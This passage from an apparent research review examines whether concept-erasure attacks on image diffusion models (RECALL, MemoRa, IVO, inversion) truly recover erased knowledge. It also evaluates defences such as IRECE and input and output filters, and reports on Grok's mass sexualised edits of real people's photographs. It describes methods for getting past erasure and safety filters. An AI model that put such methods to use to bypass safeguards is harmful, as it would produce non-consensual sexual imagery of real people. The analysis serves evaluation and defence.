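Using the same pictures for every model helps, provided the analysis keeps the results paired. Suppose the 100 churches divide up as follows.

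| | Naive model succeeds | Naive model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Erased model succeeds** | 50 | 30 |
| **Erased model fails** | 5 | 15 |

The two models disagree on 35 pictures, split 30 to 5. If neither model had an advantage, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about twice in 100,000 tries. Pairing the results by picture also lowers the standard error of the 25-point difference from 6.4 points to 5.4.

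To estimate an interval for the score, the evaluator can draw 100 pictures at random from the set, allowing repeats, keep each picture's results from all the models together, and recalculate the score. Repeating this a few thousand times gives an interval that accounts for the pairing.

More outputs don't always mean more evidence. Fifty prompts combined with one church picture test only that picture, and 1,000 images from one edited model test only that model. A claim about ESD in general needs several edited models, each from a separate training run.

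### What can distort the score

Classifier errors matter less than one might expect, as long as they are the same for every model. If a classifier recognises a share s of real churches and mislabels a share f of other images, a true rate p appears as

$$f+(s-f)\,p$$

f and s cancel out of excess recovery when they are the same for all three rates, but not when the models produce different kinds of images. If the classifier wrongly labels an extra 5% of the erased model's images as churches, perhaps because that model often draws grey stone, the true score in the example is 0.5. People should therefore check a sample of images from each model without knowing which model produced them.

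A damaged erased model lowers the score, and a naive model that generates poor images raises it. The lighthouse check for textual inversion also works here. If the erased model falls 15 points behind the original on lighthouses, which the developer did not erase, general damage may explain a 15-point shortfall on churches.

Unequal tuning is easy to miss. Researchers usually adjust an attack until it works well on erased models, then run the finished version on the control. If a few hours of tuning would have raised the naive model's rate from 55% to 70%, the score should have been 0.4, not 0.625. Each model should get the same number of tuning trials, on pictures that are not in the final test.

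### RECALL: an optimised picture with the original prompt

*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RECALL, an attack that uses Stable Diffusion's ability to take a picture and a prompt together. The attacker supplies a reference picture of the concept and leaves the prompt unchanged. The attack starts from a blend of 25% reference and 75% noise, then adjusts the blend until the erased model's noise predictions for it resemble its predictions for the reference. The erased model then receives the adjusted picture along with the prompt.

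The attack also mixes in more of the reference at intervals, 5% each time. If it runs to the end, it does this ten times, which brings the reference's share to at least 40%, although most successful attacks stop earlier. The optimised picture may therefore contain a good deal of the concept.

Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods. The table gives average success rates, including those of simpler inputs and of the text attack UnlearnDiffAtk.

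| Input to the erased models | Nudity (%) | Van Gogh (%) | Church (%) | Parachute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 24.3 | 59.6 | 26.4 | 19.0 |
| Reference picture | 9.0 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 83.2 |
| Prompt and reference picture | 27.7 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 69.2 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 63.9 | 97.2 | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| RECALL | 80.8 | 97.4 | 73.4 | 97.0 |

For parachutes, the unoptimised picture alone reached 83%, so the 97% is weak evidence of memory. For Van Gogh, the picture added almost nothing to what a text attack could do. The prompt alone reached 60%, partly because the test counted any image as a success if the classifier ranked Van Gogh among its ten most likely styles.

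The church result is more interesting because the prompt and reference together reached only 35%, and the optimisation added 39 points. The optimisation may have bypassed the edit or put a clearer church in the picture. Running the classifier on the optimised pictures would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues do not report those scores.

The stopping rule also favours RECALL. The attack stops as soon as the concept appears and counts as a failure only if the concept hasn't appeared after 50 steps, whereas the simple inputs apparently got one try. Like keeping the best of 24 images, this gives classifier errors more chances to count as successes, so a control model would need the same 50 chances.

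Liu and colleagues argue that RECALL recovers the concept instead of transforming the reference, because its outputs are more varied than those from the reference alone. But the prompts differ and the sampler adds fresh noise, so the outputs would vary even if every generated church got its shape from the reference. This variety also doesn't show that any output contains a correct detail missing from the input.

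Three other church pictures used as references gave similar results, with rates of 92% to 96% on ESD and 66% to 72% on UCE. For nudity, pictures of people in swimwear worked better than pictures of a clothed person or a bird, which did little more than the prompt alone. So the attack needs a picture that is at least close to the concept. This would be true whether the picture supplied the missing content or triggered knowledge the model had retained.

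Liu and colleagues ran a comparison that comes close to a concept-naive control, although they present it as a test of newer models. They used UCE to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images, and then attacked it with RECALL. The attack succeeded on 70.4% of 142 prompts, compared with 76.8% for version 1.4. The difference of about 6 points has a standard error of about 5, so there is little sign that the attack depended on how much explicit material was in the training data. The filter missed some images and the versions differ in other ways, but running RECALL on the unedited version 2.0 would be a useful next step.

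### Memory Self-Regeneration: inversion followed by relearning

Polowczyk and colleagues define Memory Self-Regeneration as the task of restoring an erased concept from a few pictures. Their method, MemoRa, inverts the pictures with the erased model and blends pairs of the resulting latents to create more examples. It then trains a small adapter on the enlarged set, which takes about 15 minutes. After that, the model can generate the concept from ordinary prompts.

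They measure success with a Knowledge Recovery Score:

$$\text{KRS} = \frac{\text{erased after attack}-\text{erased before attack}}{\text{original}-\text{erased before attack}}$$

The KRS resembles excess recovery but subtracts the erased model's own rate before the attack, so it counts everything the model learned from the pictures as recovered knowledge. If training raises an erased model's rate from 5% to 80% and the original model's rate is 95%, the KRS is 0.83. A concept-naive model whose rate rose from 0% to 55% with the same training would score 0.58, even though it had no knowledge of the concept to recover.

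The table gives KRS as a percentage. The last column gives the FID of the nudity-erased models before the attack. Lower FID is better, and the original model scores 17.0.

| Erasure method | KRS, nudity | KRS, church | KRS, parachute | FID before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60 | 72 | 81 | 18.1 |
| SalUn | 8 | 62 | 85 | 33.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 18 | 4 | 19.2 |
| EraseDiff | 7 | 51 | 52 | 233.2 |
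| Scissorhands | 0 | 2 | 0 | 129.3 |

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, where the concept returns quickly and was presumably only hidden, from long-term forgetting, where the edit has replaced it. But a low score can have other causes, such as damage to the model. The FID values suggest that EraseDiff and Scissorhands left the nudity models barely able to draw anything, which may explain their low scores for nudity.

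AdvUnlearn is a clearer counterexample. Polowczyk and colleagues place its nudity model in the long-term group, whose methods they say replace the original knowledge. But if AdvUnlearn changed only the text encoder, the denoising network still has everything it learned. MemoRa adapts that network but still sends the prompt through the altered encoder, which may be why it does poorly. With an empty prompt, TINA+ redrew 88% of parachutes on AdvUnlearn.

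Two smaller MemoRa experiments suggest that the supplied pictures contribute a lot. On ESD, MemoRa brought nudity back in 83% of cases with one pair of pictures and 68% with three pairs, but general image quality was much worse with one pair. The adapter may have been imposing those two pictures on everything. Stopping the inversion earlier, which leaves more of the source picture in the latent, also raised the rate from 58% to 68%.

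The best evidence for memory comes from a test that withheld part of the concept. The adapter was trained only on nude men, and the ESD model was then prompted for women. In 100 images, detections of exposed female breasts rose from 39 to 158, the same number as for the original model. The training pictures can't have supplied that anatomy directly. But a model that had learned about bodies from swimwear and paintings might still extrapolate some of it, so the test needs a comparison with a model trained on filtered data.

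### IVO: starting noise optimised towards the original model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, introduced IVO (Initial latent Variable Optimization). IVO inverts a reference picture of the erased concept into a seed, then adjusts the seed so that the erased model's predictions match the original model's for the same prompt. A second objective keeps the output close to the prompt's meaning. They report that, across eight erasure methods, IVO brought concepts back more effectively than the attacks they compared it with.

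IVO gives the erased model more information about the target than plain inversion does. The seed already encodes a picture of a church, and the original model, which can draw churches, then guides each correction. Success therefore shows that some seed makes the erased model draw a church, but the church may have come from the reference picture, the original model's guidance or the erased model's weights.

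Li and colleagues recognise that a high success rate can come from fooling the classifier, so they also use CLIP to measure how well outputs match the prompt. This is a sensible check on the classifier, but it does not detect reproduction, because a perfect copy of a church picture also matches the word "church" well.

The evaluator could learn more by testing the two stages separately. One test would run the optimisation from a random seed, which removes the reference picture but keeps the original model's guidance. The other would use the inverted seed alone. The evaluator should also run both tests on a concept-naive model, with the same guidance from the original model. If the naive model produced churches about as often as the erased model, the guidance and the picture would be enough to explain IVO's success.

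### The published attacks compared

In the table, "none" means that the paper and its appendices do not report the control, and a dash leaves the question open.

| Study | What the attacker supplied | Input-only baseline | Random network | Concept-naive model | Novelty check | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusanovsky and colleagues | seed from a picture, plus its caption | – | – | – | outputs copy the source by design | the erased model can redraw the picture |
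| Weng and colleagues, inverted seeds | seed from a picture | 96.1% | – | – | – | reproduction is enough to explain the rates |
| Xiang and colleagues, TINA | seed from a picture, no prompt | – | 60% for Van Gogh, 88% for Taylor Swift | – | – | little beyond copying for Van Gogh |
| Xiang and colleagues, TINA+ | seed from a picture, no prompt | 100% for celebrities | 0% for both | none | none | redrawing needs a trained model, but perhaps not the concept |
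| Liu and colleagues, RECALL | optimised picture and prompt | none | none | none | variety of outputs only | erasure is easy to get around; memory is plausible for churches |
| Polowczyk and colleagues, MemoRa | a few pictures and extra training | – | – | – | prompts for the sex not shown in training | fast relearning; some evidence of memory for nudity |
| Li and colleagues, IVO | inverted picture, prompt and the original model's predictions | – | – | – | – | some seed brings the concept back |
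| Pham and colleagues, textual inversion | 6 to 30 pictures, as one learned word | – | – | example pictures, no rates | new images from random seeds | moderate evidence of memory |
| Shi and colleagues, SAE-Audit | direction from the original model | no picture supplied | – | – | new scenes, with human ratings for cats | the erased model can still use the direction |
| Lu and colleagues, added noise | prompt and random noise | no picture supplied | – | – | no picture to copy | good evidence that the model kept the concept |

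The added-noise probe needs the fewest controls because it supplies the least information. Among the attacks that start from a picture, TINA+ has the most convincing random-network result and MemoRa has the best novelty check.

The column for concept-naive models has only one entry, the fewest of any column, although this control matters most for attacks that supply a picture. That entry, for textual inversion, has no success rates, so we can't calculate excess recovery from it. For the other attacks in the table, the published results are consistent with anything from no memory to nearly complete memory, depending on how well a capable model without the concept would have done.

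## Does it matter where the content came from if the erased model still produces it?

The controls described so far test whether an erased model kept its knowledge of a concept, but many people who want a concept erased care about whether certain pictures appear. A woman who finds a sexual image of herself online suffers the same harm whether the model used knowledge it had kept of what naked bodies look like or derived it from the user's input.

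### Erasure as a promise about outputs

On one view, a developer who erases nudity promises that the model will not produce it, so any input that yields nudity breaks the promise. The promise has to cover pictures as well as prompts, because people routinely upload pictures to editing products. Weng and colleagues point out that image-editing software widely uses inversion, so a seed computed from a photograph is a fairly ordinary input for such software.

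Recent European law is close to this view. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI "nudification" tools since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the provisional deal behind the ban also covered systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images. Under a rule like that, a company presumably could not defend itself by arguing that its model had never learned about nudity and was only extrapolating. A company with working safeguards would also not have to prove that its model had forgotten anything.

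This standard is also much easier to test. An evaluator can count the bad outputs and doesn't need a concept-naive model.

### Redrawing a picture the user already has

The opposing view is that inversion usually gives someone only a slightly worse copy of a file they already had, such as a photograph of a church recovered at 28.7 decibels. If that counts as a failure of erasure, the developer has to stop the model from reproducing pictures of churches. Removing its knowledge of churches may not be enough, since even networks with random weights can copy pictures. The developer could damage the model until it no longer reconstructs anything, but then nobody could use it for edits such as brightening a wedding photograph.

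Blocking only churches creates a different problem, because a system that redraws barns and town halls but not churches needs some part that can recognise churches. A model that had lost the concept would redraw a church as readily as any other stone building. The more completely a model forgets churches, the less it can do by itself to keep them out of its outputs, so erasing the concept and blocking it conflict to some extent.

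In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss a practical version of this disagreement, whether an editing service should adjust the brightness of a violent photograph. The request is harmless, the violence is already in the picture, and the edit may cause no new harm. But improving the quality of a sexual or hateful image could help it spread. They score refusal as the better result, though they call the choice debatable and dependent on the service and its policy.

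### What the user gains

Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate the things a user might ask for.

| Request | Does the input show the erased concept? | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture back | yes | little, except perhaps better quality |
| Variations on the picture | yes | more pictures, some with new content |
| A supplied person in a new scene | the person, but not the scene | a false record of something that never happened |
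| Erased content added to an ordinary photograph | no | the content itself |

Variations can matter a good deal when the erased concept is a style. A user with one painting may be able to produce a hundred more like it, and these could compete with the artist's own work even if the model got the style entirely from that painting.

Placing a person in a new scene is a hard case for both views. If a user supplies a photograph of an erased actor and asks for a picture of him at a political rally, the model needs only its general ability to generate faces and crowds, so even perfect erasure of the actor would not prevent the fake.

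An erased model that adds the erased content to an ordinary photograph has failed on either view. If the user uploads a picture of an empty field and the model adds a convincing church, the input-only baseline is close to zero and the output clearly goes beyond the input. This is also better evidence of surviving knowledge than a redrawn church, although a claim about memory would still require testing the same edits on a concept-naive model.

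### Sexualised photographs on X in January 2026

DW reported that in late December 2025, users of the social network X got an "edit image" button for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also had a public account on X, where people could ask it to alter photographs and everyone could see the results. Many users asked it to undress women and children in photographs or to put them in bikinis.

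Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million (41%) were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that there were about three million sexualised images over a slightly longer period, including some 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000.

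These totals do not show exactly how many real people's photographs Grok altered. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the nonprofit counted swimwear and did not separate edited photographs from images made from text alone. But AI Forensics, a European research group, found in its brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 95% of the posts calling on Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that most users were working from someone else's picture. The group also stresses that nobody had to get around any safeguard, because simple requests were enough.

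X restricted image generation to paying users around 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer undress images of real people, according to Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. In samples that AI Forensics collected, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from 53% to below 10% by mid-January. However, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Reuters reporters later got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the subjects did not consent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

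None of these accounts suggests that xAI had used concept erasure on Grok, so the case does not test that method. Such images dropped rapidly on X while the app kept producing them, which looks more like a change to the rules around the model than to its weights. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, likewise blames the lack of safeguards, which xAI had removed or never built.

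The case does show why the output view is so persuasive for editing products. Users typically supplied an ordinary photograph, and Grok added the sexual content. Researchers might have learned something about Grok's training by comparing it with a model trained without nudity, but the comparison would have made no difference to the people in the photographs.

### Which measure fits which claim

Output safety should be measured by the raw success rate, without subtracting a concept-naive model's rate, because the subtraction would discount every harmful picture that a capable model can produce by extrapolation. The test inputs need to be realistic. For an editing product, they should include ordinary photographs with requests to add the concept, as well as pictures that already show it.

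A developer who says that an edit removed a concept from the weights is making a claim about the model's knowledge, and excess recovery is a suitable measure for testing that claim. A low raw recovery rate wouldn't support it, because a filter on the unedited model can also produce a low rate.

Misuse risk depends on what the model lets someone do that they could not do before:

$$\text{added capability} = P(\text{harmful result}\mid\text{with the model}) - P(\text{harmful result}\mid\text{without it})$$

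In the invented experiment with hidden church towers, the erased model had a raw success rate of 80% and an excess recovery of 0.625. The masked pictures alone scored 20%, so the erased model adds 60 percentage points for a user with no other tool. The concept-naive model scored 55% and would have added 35 points, so a model that had perfectly forgotten church towers would still have given the user more than half of the 60-point gain.

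Whether an attack matters depends partly on what other tools users have, and they usually have some. Anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so an attack on an erased copy gives a misuser almost nothing new. The same attack could matter a great deal if the developer had released only the erased version. It also matters how easy a tool is to use and how widely its images spread. Experts told Conger and colleagues that other tools could already make sexualised fakes, but that the scale and public nature of the images on X were unique. For comparison, one of the largest forums for such material had hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

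A concept detector alone is a poor measure of whether a result is harmful. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei and Abdel Magid, 2026) evaluates a different defence, which adds faint noise to photographs so that other people's models cannot edit them well. It uses 648 synthetic clothed adults and scores each edit on whether it is sexualised, looks natural and leaves the person recognisable. PSNR, the pixel measure that inversion studies rely on, was essentially uncorrelated with protection. Nudity detectors also miss some harmful images. AI Forensics argues that an image can harm someone without being sexually explicit, such as one that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

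### IRECE: blocking the concept during generation

IRECE, the defence by Weng and colleagues mentioned earlier, interrupts sampling after about ten steps to overwrite the erased concept with noise. To find the concept, it adds up cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the latent responds to the concept's name, and marks every position where the total reaches a threshold. Those positions then receive fresh noise ξ:

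$$z_t^* = (1-M)\odot z_t + M\odot \xi$$

M is 1 at the marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The latent is still mostly noise at this stage, so the new noise blends in. The erased model then fills the gap using whatever surrounds it, so IRECE in effect turns an inversion attack into an inpainting task.

The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the object, averaged over ten classes. The inverted seeds were run with null text.

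| Erased model | Plain prompt, random seed | White-box seed | White-box seed with IRECE | Black-box seed | Black-box seed with IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 92.9 | 35.1 | 57.3 | 29.0 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 94.9 | 54.4 | 95.2 | 54.7 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 94.4 | 42.2 | 79.0 | 37.9 |

These reductions are large, but every rate stays above the rate for plain prompts. The results also vary a lot by class. For ESD with white-box seeds, IRECE cut the rate from 90.7% to 9.3% for trucks, but only from 98.0% to 62.7% for cars. It helped less when the prompt named the class and so steered the model toward putting the object back. In that test, ESD's rate fell from 57.5% to 44.2%.

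IRECE blocks output without changing any weights, so it removes no knowledge. It also needs a model that still recognises the concept. In the main description, the attention maps come from the original model, so the developer has to keep that model running beside the erased one. In the supplement's algorithm, the maps come from the erased model itself when the test is white-box. That can work only if the erased model still links the word "truck" to the truck's location, so the defence's success would be evidence that part of the concept survived the edit.

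The white-box results are also limited, because an attacker who has the erased model's weights can run the model without IRECE. The defence helps only if the attacker must generate the final image on a service that someone else controls.

IRECE weakens the argument that blocking a concept means breaking reconstruction in general. In the example pictures, the rest of the scene stays largely intact, and some objects turn into something else. But Weng and colleagues found that adding the noise too early disrupts the whole picture, while adding it too late leaves visible seams and traces of the object. They do not report how often IRECE damages pictures that never contained the concept. Like other masks, IRECE is poorly suited to styles.

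*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's estimate of the finished image at two points during generation, and steers the remaining steps towards a chosen substitute only if a detector finds the concept. It too leaves the weights unchanged. Meng, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary safety checker on the finished image works well, but it can only withhold the picture, whereas their method still gives the user one.

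### Filters on uploaded and finished pictures

A filter on uploaded pictures can stop a user from redrawing or varying a picture that already shows the concept. But it has nothing to detect in an ordinary photograph that the user wants to sexualise. To catch that, the service has to check the request, the picture and request together, or the generated image.

Yang and colleagues tested deployed editing systems in these situations. They paired each of 660 pictures with nine instructions and sent them to older image models from Google and OpenAI, among others. The systems responded much more to the words than to the pictures.

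| Request | Google's system blocked (%) | OpenAI's system blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful edit, any picture | 87.1 | 81.6 |
| Harmful edit, ordinary photograph | 88.8 | 68.5 |
| Neutral edit, unsafe picture | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Harmless or protective edit | 14.0 | 11.5 |

OpenAI's system allowed almost a third of the harmful edits to ordinary photographs, although Yang and colleagues counted any returned image as allowed, and some of those images may have been harmless. What a picture showed generally had little effect on whether a request was allowed, but sexual pictures were the main exception. In that category, Google's system allowed 65.2% of requests on safe pictures but only 24.4% on unsafe ones. Filtering uploads is therefore feasible, at least for content that classifiers recognise well. However, the last row shows that filtering can also block requests to blur or hide sensitive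 content.

A filter on finished images has the advantage of checking what the user is about to receive, whatever input produced it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts led the model to generate 685 images that broke the company's rules. The check on finished images caught 87.3% of them, the check on prompts caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%, missing 27 images. OpenAI gives no separate figure for its filter on uploaded pictures, the filter that matters most for redrawing.

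An output filter can't determine from a beach photograph alone whether the person agreed to appear in a swimsuit. The service may have to compare the result with the uploaded photograph, or judge the photograph and request together before generating anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a combined check of this kind. When the company tested its main 2.5 model with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images, 10.4% led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% got past them. That is a good result for output safety, but it came mostly from blocking, so it reveals little about what the model could generate without the safeguards.

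Filters and changes to the model can also work together. In one mode of Images 2.0, the model was trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones, and only 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The filters caught a smaller share of the rule-breaking images in that mode, 87.5%, but the proportion of all images that were harmful and undetected was about the same, at 0.8% compared with 0.9% in the standard mode. Erasure could also reduce the number of harmful images a filter has to catch, even if it only suppresses the concept.

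These filters are of little use once a developer publishes the weights. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that users can remove prompt filters, output checkers and guidance added during sampling. Yang and colleagues found that Alibaba's hosted image editor blocked 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual pictures, while a downloaded copy of the underlying model blocked none. For published weights, a promise about outputs therefore depends on what the edit did to the model itself. Removing the knowledge could keep that promise for plain prompts and make it harder to add the concept to ordinary photographs, but users could probably still redraw pictures they already have.
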